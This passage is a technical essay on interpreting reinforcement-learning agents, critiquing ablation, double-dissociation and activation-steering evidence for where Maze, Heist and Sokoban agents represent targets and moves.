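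Task difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Cart-pole swing-up includes everything in cart-pole balance and adds the swing-up, so we would expect first-layer damage to hurt performance on it more. Difficulty explains less well why second-layer damage ruins the balancing agent but barely affects the pendulum agent, though spare capacity could explain that.

Two of the failures described in the study, both in the cart-pole swing-up agent, also fit the inference badly. With one block of first-layer units removed, the agent swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. With a block of second-layer units removed, it swung the pole up and balanced it for a moment, then lost it, and the pole kept spinning. So the swing-up worked both times, even when the damage was in the layer supposedly responsible for it. These are only two examples. Scoring the swing-up and the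 balancing separately for every block in this network would test the inference much better than comparing total reward across tasks.

Even if this result were sound, we could infer little about Heist from it. These agents receive a few numbers, such as the pole's angle and speed, instead of an image, so they don't have to locate anything visually. Each also has one fixed objective, so it never chooses between targets.

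### Double dissociations in networks without modules

Even if an experimenter got the invented Heist table from a single network, that network might still have no part that finds the target and no part that moves the player. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut examined a neural network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning and has no separate components for different kinds of word. Damaging it still produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words.

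The network learned to read 40 words. Its 32 letter units feed ten hidden units, which feed 98 units for features of meaning. Ten "clean-up" units then exchange signals with the meaning units until the pattern settles, and further layers turn the meaning into sounds. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from letter units to hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

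Both sets of connections process every word. The connections from the letters produce a rough version of the meaning, and the clean-up units correct it. Concrete words have more features of meaning in this network, which makes their patterns more stable, so the clean-up units can correct them even when the rough version is poor. Abstract words have fewer features and depend more on a good rough version. Damage at either site therefore affects both kinds of word, but by different amounts.

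The same thing could happen in Heist. Conv3a might produce a rough map of keys and walls, and fc1 might refine it, with both layers contributing to both functions. If the target score depended more on the rough map and the movement score more on the refinements, damaging each layer would produce a double dissociation even though the earlier layer wasn't specialized for finding the goal, nor the later one for choosing the action.

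Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), replies that the dispute with Plaut is mostly about terminology. The two damaged sites do contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, and the only question is whether to call them modules. But the wording matters for the Heist claim, because "contributes more to choosing the target" is a much weaker statement than "finds the target".

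Bullinaria also warns about small networks, where a single hidden unit can act like a module. If a unit's contribution to an output is larger than the sum of all the contributions, removing it can change the answer completely. This was common in a network with 30 hidden units and rare in one with 100. In earlier work with Nick Chater, Bullinaria had found that convincing double dissociations in small networks became single dissociations as the networks grew. Heist's convolutional layers have only 32 channels each, and the object directions in the CoinRun agent lay almost entirely along single channels. An experimenter should therefore damage many different sets of channels before trusting a pattern from one of them.

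Chance can also produce the pattern in larger networks. Davies describes an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow on a network that forms plurals and past tenses by a single route. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed almost intact while performance on irregular verbs fell by at least half. One copy showed the reverse. The copies therefore included a double dissociation, even though the network had no separate parts for regular and irregular verbs.

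Damage experiments can mislead even when engineers know exactly how a system works, as they do with a microprocessor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that a particular transistor was specialized for Donkey Kong.

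Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and removing one stops a single game when only that game needs the circuit. They suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also suggest that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might separate functions roughly. Heist's two scores have the same weakness as the games, because each depends on many operations. For example, channels that detect dead ends could matter more for reaching the right key than for making legal moves, even if they don't compute which key is the right one.

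### What a double dissociation can still support

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules, but points out that no scientific evidence works like a proof. What it can do is make one explanation more probable relative to another. Let D be the double dissociation, T2 the theory that two parts do the work and T1 the theory that one does. Bayes' theorem gives

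Pr(T2 | D) / Pr(T1 | D) = [Pr(D | T2) / Pr(D | T1)] × [Pr(T2) / Pr(T1)].

The evidence favours two parts if it is more likely under T2 than under T1. In Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network, the chance that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 0.0000013,

or about 1.3 in a million. If a network with two routes produced such pairs more often, finding one would count in favour of two routes. But this small probability applies only to a pair picked at random. An experimenter who searches thousands of damaged copies for the clearest pair has a far better chance of finding one under either theory.

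Chater rejects double dissociation as a rule for discovering modules but still thinks damage can tell researchers a lot, since even a single dissociation is informative if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. This suggests using damage experiments in Heist for the more modest purpose of testing accounts of what a layer does. If damaging conv3a made the agent navigate competently to the wrong key, that would count against any account in which the layer only supplies information about walls, even if no one found the reverse dissociation.

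Teuber counted two patients with opposite impairments as a double dissociation only if their injuries were in different places. Many neuropsychologists now omit the condition about location, but Davies argues that adding it can strengthen the case for separate systems. Experimenters can easily meet this condition in a network because they choose where to damage it.

### Modules that training put there

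Lesions are easier to interpret when a network has visibly separate parts. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, encouraged such parts to form during training. They gave every unit a position on a plane and added a penalty to the training objective,

λ Σ d|w|,

where w is a connection's weight, d is the distance between the two units it joins and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Long connections cost more than short ones, so training tends to cut them. At intervals the algorithm also swapped the positions of units within a layer if that lowered the total cost.

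The agent had to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving balls. Its inputs were the coordinates of the goal and the balls relative to itself, and its actions were steps left, right, up and down. As λ rose, the policy network split into two parts, one for the horizontal axis and one for the vertical. The parts still shared features in the first layer of weights but became independent in the next two. The split reduced the average return, by about 21 per cent once it appeared in every training run.

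Soligo and colleagues then disabled one part at a time by setting all its weights and biases to −5.

| | Left or right (% of moves) | Up or down (% of moves) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 51 | 48 | 0.688 |
| Horizontal part disabled | 0 | 100 | 0.151 |
| Vertical part disabled | 100 | 0 | 0.176 |

This is a very clean double dissociation within one network. The disappearance of some moves is weak evidence on its own, because large negative weights and biases leading to an action will suppress it whatever the hidden units compute. The remaining moves provide stronger evidence because they did not become more dangerous. About 8 per cent of them ended the episode in failure, compared with 9 to 11 per cent in the original network. A comparison with an agent that moves at random along one axis would show how much of this low failure rate is due to skill.

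The two parts also lie side by side, each running from the inputs to the actions. Each part handles both finding the goal and moving towards it along its own axis, so the two functions aren't divided between them. The inputs already give the goal's position, though, which leaves little for a goal-finding part to do. A follow-up project, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, includes a task in which the agent has to go to the correct one of several keys, and the modules again appear to control movement along different axes. In a first trial on Pong, with one training run, the network formed a single module. So even when training favours separate parts, they need not match the functions a researcher had in mind.

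### What the test would take in an agent that sees images

For Heist, an experimenter would damage copies of one trained network at two depths, using several strengths at each, and plot each copy's target score against its movement score. If both functions depended on a single resource, the amount left would determine both scores, and neither could rise as the resource shrank. The points from both depths would then lie on one rising curve. The invented scores (35, 90) and (88, 55) cannot lie on such a curve, because the second pair has a higher target score but a lower movement score. With this plot, the experimenter also doesn't need to decide how much late damage equals a given amount of early damage.

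Points off the curve would rule out a single resource but not a network like Plaut's, in which both sites serve both functions unequally. If one score stayed level while the other fell to chance, that would be better evidence against such a network. The experimenter would also need to repeat the test in several independently trained agents.

In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire. Its network has three convolutional layers followed by dense ones. They divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of units and zeroed the weights of one group at a time. Each ablation shifted the robot's movement in one direction, whatever the image showed. Across five separately trained networks, the groups fell into six types, and each type appeared in at least four of the networks. This is decent evidence that late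 units push the robot in particular directions. But Lillian and colleagues damaged only one depth, so their experiment cannot show a dissociation between early and late layers.

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, came closer. Their agent controls a simulated rat with 38 joint movements, using a 64 × 64 camera image and signals from its body. A "core" module feeds a policy module that produces the movements, and both have memory. In one task the rat has to tap an orb with a forepaw and tap it again 800 milliseconds later. Between the two taps, the experimenters held selected units at their average activity. Holding 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted the spinning jump that the rat uses to reach the orb. Holding core units left the jump largely intact, but the rat sometimes missed the orb.

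A well-formed jump in the wrong direction is the kind of error that the two-stage account predicts after early damage. But Merel and colleagues describe a mild effect and illustrate it with videos rather than a count of misses. They analysed two trained agents. The design also encouraged the division, because the core learned only from errors in the value estimate, while the policy module learned to produce the movements. In the Heist agent, errors in both the value estimate and the policy train every shared layer. The rat's policy module also receives image features directly, so it still gets visual input when the core is damaged, whereas the Heist network has no such bypass.

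The reverse result, in which damage to the policy spoils the movement but spares the aim, would be hard to obtain from the same task, because the experimenter can't tell from a disrupted jump where the rat was trying to go.

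## Replacing and shifting activations

Ablation removes information from a network, which usually makes the agent worse in a way that is hard to interpret. Resampling replaces the information with different information, so an experimenter can predict a particular new behaviour and look for it.

### Swapping the cheese signal between mazes

Mini and colleagues used resampling to test the eleven cheese-tracking channels of their Maze agent. They had found these by moving the cheese around and looking through all 128 channels by eye for positive activations that moved with it. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid, so the layer has 32,768 activations in all. The test has five steps:

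1. Take a maze A and generate a second maze, B, with different walls.
2. Run the network on B and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on A up to the same point.
4. Overwrite the eleven channels with the saved values and leave the other 117 alone.
5. Let the rest of the network run and read off the action probabilities.

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should often choose a different move. Mini and colleagues checked whether the swap changed the agent's most probable action at the decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner. (In training, the cheese was always somewhere in that corner.) Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action in 40 per cent of cases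 when the cheese positions differed and in 11 per cent when they matched.

This is good evidence that later layers use the information these channels carry about the cheese's position. It is less clear how much of the cheese's influence runs through these channels, because the real cheese is still in the image and the other 117 channels may still carry its position. The new position may also lie along the path the agent already preferred, in which case its move should stay the same. Moving the real cheese to the new position and counting how often the preferred action changes would show how close 40 per cent is to the maximum.

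Mini and colleagues also compared the cheese channels with eleven others picked at random. This time they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Average change in action probabilities (%) | Same cheese position | Random cheese position |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The changes are small partly because most squares of a maze lie in corridors, where only one or two moves make sense wherever the cheese is. As predicted, the cheese's position makes a difference in the top row and almost no difference in the bottom row. But the 0.88 should be close to zero if the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, and it is higher than either figure for the other channels. Mini and colleagues had expected stronger results, and suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large influence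 on the agent's moves. Tests of two single channels showed a similar pattern. Resampling channel 55, one of the eleven, changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with it elsewhere. Resampling channel 52, which does not follow the cheese, changed them by 0.06 per cent in both cases.

### Writing in a target by hand

The researchers could also redirect the agent without a second maze. They chose a destination and set the activation at the corresponding grid point in channel 55 to +5.5. Values away from the cheese are usually around −0.2. The agent often went there instead of to the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations. Sometimes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

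To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t),

where the a's are the moves along the shortest path to the square, the s's are the positions along it, and π is the probability that the agent makes the move. P is a kind of average probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. On 13 × 13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they put +1.0 in all eleven channels. The difference is larger than it looks. For a path of ten steps, 0.647 per step gives a 1.3 per cent chance of walking straight there, and 0.695 gives 2.6 per cent.

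These averages include squares that the agent was likely to reach anyway. Steering worked best near the path from the bottom left, where the agent starts, to the top right corner, and got harder with distance from that path. The edits still raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance.

Real cheese still attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did. Undiscovered cheese-tracking circuits are probably one reason, but the edits are also crude imitations of cheese. The 16 × 16 grid doesn't line up with the game's 25 × 25 squares, and real cheese is unlikely to produce the same value in all eleven channels. Resampling the eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the chosen square would use natural values. If real cheese still worked better, the difference would have to come from other channels.

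### A goal or a belief

When Mini and colleagues published these results online, they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change that belief but not the motivation. A reply defended "motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a location that moves with the cheese, which includes a channel that supplies the location. The reply added that any motivation, examined closely enough, will consist of parts that don't look like motivation.

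The reply is reasonable, but the difference between a belief about the cheese and a representation of the current target matters for a localisation claim. The belief should be present whether or not the agent goes for the cheese, while the target representation should change with the agent's choice, marking the cheese on some runs and the corner on others.

On this test, the channels look more like a belief. When Mini and colleagues resampled them from mazes with the cheese near the top right corner, the agent went to the new position. When they resampled from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the agent mostly headed for the top right instead, as it tends to do when real cheese is far from that corner. It seems that these channels supply a position and other parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there.

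A second kind of edit supports this. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting it during play greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at decision squares in 100 mazes. In many mazes, though not all, the agent then behaved just as it did with the cheese removed from the image. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector had no effect, which suggests that it signals the presence of cheese rather than the motivation to reach it. Extra motivation should make the agent pursue the cheese more, whereas a stronger signal that cheese is present should make little difference to an agent that already detects it.

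A fairly simple version of the resampling experiment could test this directly. It would use mazes where the agent goes for the corner, and resample the eleven channels from mazes with the cheese in the same place, including some where the agent went for the cheese and some where it didn't. If the channels hold only a belief, both kinds of donor maze should have the same effect. If they hold the agent's choice, donor mazes where it went for the cheese should turn it towards the cheese.

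In Mini and colleagues' larger set of mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so two mazes picked independently would lead to different choices in 2 × 0.714 × 0.286 ≈ 41 per cent of cases. If the channels fully determined the choice, same-position swaps could change the preferred action about that often. The true figure would be lower, because mazes with the cheese in the same place tend to lead to the same choice. Even so, the existing 11 per cent suggests there isn't much room for a choice signal.

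Such tests are limited in Maze because it has only one object to pursue. With several objects, an experimenter can try to change which one the agent pursues without changing where it represents them as being, then rearrange the objects and see whether the agent still goes to the new target. Changing the target can be easier by editing weights than by editing activations, as it was for the Craftax agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*.

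### Shifting whole layers of the Heist agent

The Heist study first recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze and made four versions of the frame at each step, each with a different one of the game's four entities at the end of the arm. Averaged over positions, many channels responded to all four entities but at different levels. Over the walk, each channel's activations for the four entities rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The study concludes that the agent uses the same channels for every entity and encodes which one it is pursuing in the level of activation.

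The high correlations are weak evidence for this, because the four frames differ only in one small object and the player's movement affects all four alike. The different levels are more interesting, but a channel that responds to colour would also produce them, whatever the agent's goal.

If the level encodes the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change the target. The study tested this in the lock-free cross maze, where the unedited agent takes the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. An agent choosing an arm at random would do so in 25 per cent.

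Adding 4.8 to the activations throughout conv4a made the agent take the green key in 94 per cent of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key in 52 per cent. Much smaller offsets were enough in conv2a, where adding 0.30 made it take the red key in 75 per cent of runs and adding 0.40 made it take the gem in 12.2 per cent. Steering towards the gem worked best in conv1a, where the agent took it in 50 per cent of runs. At the largest offsets the agent more often failed to collect anything, but it generally still found its way around the maze.

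The 94 per cent figure is the most impressive of these results, because the agent could still find its way but almost always went to an entity that it rarely takes first. However, the published summary mentions only that the entities' positions varied within each arm, not that the entities changed arms. If the green key was always in the same arm, a bias towards that arm could have produced the same figure. Repeating the test with the entities shuffled between arms would show whether the edit changed the agent's preference among entities. If it did, the result would be better evidence than anything in the probe table that this network's choice of target can be changed without disrupting its ability to move towards a target.

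It is less clear why the edit works. The study points out that average activations rise as the player collects items, so a positive shift makes an early frame look like a later one, when the green key comes next. By that reasoning, a negative shift should make the frame look earlier still and leave the agent going for the blue key, but it sent the agent to the red key. The study suggests that the signal may wrap around, and acknowledges that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which entity. The offsets for the red key also have opposite signs in conv2a and conv4a. This is possible because different layers can use different codes, but it means that the experimenters found the offsets by searching and did not derive them from the explanation.

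Adding 4.8 to all of conv4a's results on every frame is the same as adding 4.8 to each of its 32 biases, the constants that its filters add to their results at every position. The offset therefore contains no information about any key or position, and the agent still gets that information from the image. In effect, the experimenters made a slightly different agent that usually takes the green key in this maze. They showed that a small change to the network can alter which entity the agent takes, but they did not find where the unedited network represents its choice.

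### Clearing part of the map

In the study's other main intervention, the experimenters set the activations at three arms of the cross maze to zero and left the fourth arm unchanged. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the unchanged arm in 100 per cent of tests. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the experimenters shuffled the entities. Intervening on 13 channels was enough to produce this effect, and leaving out a single one lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

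The study explains this as "spatial gating", in which strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as the player collects each entity. Setting a region to zero would then remove the mark.

The network's architecture raises a problem for this explanation. The published averages for one conv4a channel run from −12.6 to −0.8, so the experimenters must have recorded them before the step in the five-convolution design that turns negative results into zero. If the Heist agent keeps that step, the next layer receives 0 for any negative value, so setting a negative activation to zero changes nothing. Mini and colleagues noticed that the first step of the next block in their network also sets channel 55's negative values to zero. Their network has a skip connection that carries those values past that step, but the Heist network has none.

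In that case the intervention could only have worked by deleting positive activations. The negative regions might still help a person looking at the maps see where the agent has yet to go, but later layers could not be using them. An easy test is to zero only the negative activations in a region, then only the positive ones, and see which edit redirects the agent.

The intervention acts on places, not on the identity of what is there. Like subtracting the cheese vector, it may simply hide part of the maze. An agent that can detect only one entity will go to that one, which is weak evidence of how it chooses when it can detect four. A useful control would be to delete the entities in three arms from the image itself. If the agent then behaved as it does after the edit, the 100 per cent result could be explained without a gating mechanism.

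### Single channels and sparse autoencoders

In a third set of experiments, the researchers set one channel at one position to a chosen value and recorded which entity the agent pursued. In a given conv4a channel, different ranges of values led the agent to different entities, which fits the idea that the activation level matters. But most of the successful edits used values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of activations in ordinary play. The researchers acknowledge that these edits exploit structure in the weights and don't reproduce normal operation.

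The study also examined whether each channel might be a mixture of several cleaner signals, one per entity. Researchers often look for such signals with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. The study trained five autoencoders on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many patterns (called latents) as the layer has channels. When the rewritten activations replaced the originals, the agent performed at 102 per cent of its original level for conv3a and 99.6 per cent for conv4a. The latents behaved much like the original channels, and setting a single latent to different values could redirect the agent to several entities. The study takes this as confirmation that the agent shares channels between entities.

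That conclusion depends on how sparse the autoencoders were. With 128 latents for 32 channels, an autoencoder can copy its input without separating anything. It needs only one latent for the positive part of each channel and another for the negative part, 64 in all, since

h = max(0, h) − max(0, −h).

An autoencoder that simply copied the channels into its latents would preserve the agent's performance perfectly, and its latents would behave exactly like channels. Training penalised the use of many latents at once, which discourages copying, but the published summary gives only near-perfect reconstruction scores, not the number of latents active at a time. Without that number, the failure to find separate signals could be due to the autoencoders rather than the agent.

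### Why steering does not pick out a layer

According to the Heist study's two-stage account, the edits work in convolutional layers because they change the choice of goal before the network translates it into directions. But the offsets worked at every convolutional depth, including conv1a. Units in that layer receive input from patches only 7 pixels wide, so none of them can represent a finished choice of target. An edit there can still change the agent's target because every later layer depends on conv1a's output. Painting over the blue key in the image would surely redirect the agent too, even though the agent doesn't choose its target in the pixels.

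The study's explanation for the gem result is that an edit at conv1a comes before the network has combined its information about targets, and so bypasses the learned order. Steering would then succeed at conv4a because that layer already holds the choice, but at conv1a because that layer doesn't hold it yet. If we should expect steering to succeed in both cases, we can't use its success to identify which layer makes the choice.

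Failure in later layers would be more informative. The two-stage account predicts that edits to fc1 and fc2 disrupt movement without cleanly changing the target. The study states that late interventions would do this, but its published summary reports no offset, swap or clamp in the dense layers, so the most important comparison for the account is missing. If some offset in fc1 sent the agent to the green key in 94 per cent of runs, fc1 would pass the same test as conv4a, and the proposed boundary would lose its main experimental support. If every offset that changed the agent's behaviour left it walking into walls or drifting in one direction, the account would look much stronger.

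Experimenters can steer dense layers. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) studies a gridworld agent made only of dense layers. The agent can reach its goal by two routes. After it had learned to navigate, the experimenters tried to make it prefer one route by adding offsets to its first and second hidden layers. For some of the methods they compared, they collected activations from successful runs along each route. They chose the strength of each edit on separate validation data, which guards against picking an offset that happened to do well in one sweep. The same design would suit the cross maze, with entities in place of routes. The edit would have to change only part of what fc1 encodes, because replacing the whole layer with activations from another frame makes the agent act as it would on that frame.

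### Pathways that are silent in ordinary play

Even a precise edit with exactly the predicted result can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. This problem is clearest for edits along a direction, which is a mixture of several units. (Edits to single units are a special case, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes.) Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The input x produces the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

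y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but is always 0.

If we now run the network on x = 1 and replace the part of its activations along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on x = 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The direction seems to carry the input only because the edit used the first unit's difference between the two runs to activate the second unit, which is inactive on every real input.

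Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model has to complete with one of two names. They used an optimiser to find a direction in one block of dense units that would swap the model's preference. Patching along that direction moved the preference 46.7 per cent of the way towards the point where the model favours neither name, while replacing all of the block's activations moved it 8 per cent in the wrong direction. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to later layers, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. They use the same mechanism to explain an earlier finding that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in layers that don't appear to store it. That finding casts doubt on inferring from successful steering that a layer holds the goal.

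Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the input. Part of that unit's direction also lies in the space that cannot affect the output, because 2h₂ + h₃ stays the same if h₃ rises by 2 and h₂ falls by 1. Removing that part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, moving the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

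The reply shows that the test is unreliable as a general rule, but the problem for localisation remains because the −8 per cent result doesn't depend on that test. If replacing all of a block's activations with those from another input has almost no effect, then the block as a whole isn't passing on the information in normal operation, even if changing its activations along one direction does have an effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block might contain two signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be common.

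The cheese-channel swaps are fairly safe from this failure. In the toy network, replacing the first two units with their values from x = 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The silent unit stays at 0 because its replacement value is also 0. Mini and colleagues likewise replaced whole channels with values from real mazes, although the combination with the other 117 channels may still be unnatural. The +5.5 edit and the Heist offsets don't have this protection.

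*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that the abnormality of the edited activations did not reliably identify bad edits. In four language models, Liu and Chen planted pathways that were inactive on every test sentence. They could switch these pathways off, so they knew which successful edits depended on them. Across 1.4 million interventions, they measured the distance from the edited activations to the nearest normal ones. On a pronoun task, this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out the edits that worked through a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance, so those edits tended to be closer to normal than the others. When Liu and Chen used an optimiser to find edits in models with easily visible planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on this task came mostly through those pathways.

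The Heist study treats its single-channel edits as weaker evidence because they exceed the normal range, and its region clamps as stronger evidence because zero is a normal value. But although each zero may be normal on its own, a block of exact zeros covering three arms of a maze is surely not. The same problem arose in Liu and Chen's hardest cases, where every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

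They also propose a better check, which limits each unit in the layers after the edit to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision survives. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 at picking out successes that used the wrong pathway when individual units left their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when the units stayed within it. In Heist, an experimenter could apply the +4.8 offset while holding the units in fc1 and fc2 within the ranges they have when the agent goes for a green key in ordinary play. If the agent still went for the green key, the offset would probably be working through the normal route.

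Hidden pathways may not be common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this check found signs of one in at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits, though it can miss the hardest cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of edit on one task, when the optimiser was barred from the direction that normally carries the answer. Nobody seems to have run the check on a game-playing agent.

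### Matching any algorithm to any network

The two-stage account is an algorithm that first computes the target and then the move. Researchers can test such an account by matching each of its variables to part of a network. They replace that part's activations on one input with its activations on another, then check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of replacements that produce the expected output is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

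The result depends on what counts as a "part". In the general form of the method, a reversible map φ converts a layer's activations h into new coordinates, z = φ(h). The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ just picks out channels, as in the maze experiments, this is ordinary resampling. A linear φ can also pick out directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough φ can then identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and put the answers in the coordinates the experimenter swaps.

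This also happens in practice. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on the two-names task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Someone who searched for a "current target" variable this way might well find one in conv3a, fc2 and an untrained copy of the agent.

The Maze and Heist edits use very simple maps, so the theorem does not count directly against them. But choosing the offset, sign and layer can also give the experimenter flexibility, especially when they can't predict which values will work. Earlier work had found that the first layer of a small network was easier to match to the tested algorithms than later layers were. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, this difference disappeared with more powerful maps. A ranking of layers by how well interventions work can therefore depend on which maps the experimenter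 allows. Restricting the maps to channels or directions means assuming that the network stores its variables that way.

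## Networks whose convolutional layers already hold directions and plans

In the Heist account, the convolutional layers find the target and the dense layers choose the move. But convolutional layers can also work out routes, because a stack of small filters can follow a corridor one square at a time. At least two other kinds of agent seem to have learned to do something like this. These agents still tend to process objects before moves, so they are stronger evidence against dividing the two steps between layer types than against the order of the steps.

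### Channels for "up" and "right" in the Maze agent

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels about halfway through their Maze agent's convolutional layers. Another experimenter examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, hoping to learn why the mouse sometimes goes to the top right corner instead of the cheese.

The method compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route from the mouse to the cheese started upwards in one and to the right in the other. The mouse and the cheese stayed where they were, so a channel that changed a lot between the two mazes was probably related to the route. Channel 121 was one of these. Across the pair and rotated copies of it, the sum of the channel's activations was above 35 in the two mazes where the route started upwards and no more than 10.4 in the other six. High activations appeared only around the mouse, so the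 channel behaves like a direction attached to the mouse's current square.

The next test used random 25 × 25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The experimenter kept only mazes where channel 121 summed to more than 30. When the cheese was near the top right, as in training, it was almost always up from the mouse, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of 1,000 mazes, although this usually took it away from the cheese. In mazes with a high sum in channel 73 instead, and the cheese outside its training area, the mouse moved right 98 per cent of the time. This move led to the cheese in 33 per cent of the mazes and to the corner in 65 per cent.

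A high sum therefore predicts the move whichever goal it serves. The network must do at least part of the choosing between cheese and corner, and part of the route-finding, before the dense layers.

To check that the channel affects behaviour, the experimenter set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. Zero is a reasonable replacement because the channel is often close to zero in ordinary play. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of mazes, compared with 40 per cent for the original agent. The altered agent succeeded in 157 mazes where the original failed and failed in 35 where the original succeeded, which is far too lopsided to be chance.

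This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards, but it doesn't show that the edit made cheese a stronger influence on where the mouse goes. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so an upward push is usually a mistake when the cheese is at the bottom right. If the cheese were in the top left corner, the same edit would probably make the agent perform worse.

The experimenter hypothesizes that many channels each push the agent towards a particular move, some towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and that the dense layers mostly add up these effects. The evidence for this wider account is weaker. Of the ten channels with the largest differences, the experimenter checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, and some of the others have vague labels, such as "down or left". Setting 16 important channels to zero together changed the agent's preferences a lot in the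 original maze, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese. This suggests that either many more channels contribute or the dense layers do more than add.

Even so, this one network holds the cheese's position in its middle layers and directions in its last convolutional layer. The Heist study proposes the same order, but with the change from one to the other at a different point in the network. Similar direction channels in the Heist agent could also explain why a probe on its conv3a layer reads direction almost as well as a probe on its best dense layer.

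### Plans stored square by square

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning the pushes in advance helps.

The agents researchers have studied most closely in this game are convolutional and recurrent. Each layer applies small filters and keeps a memory at every square. The network runs through its layers several times before each move and carries the memory over to the next move. The layers have no pooling between them, so the activations at each position still correspond to one square of the board. A small dense part at the end produces the move.

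The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has three such layers, runs through them three times per move, and solves 97.3 per cent of new levels. For each square, a linear probe predicts whether the agent will push a box off that square later in the episode and, if so, whether the next such push will be up, down, left or right. The agent's later moves determine the correct answer. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers that a layer stores at the square in question.

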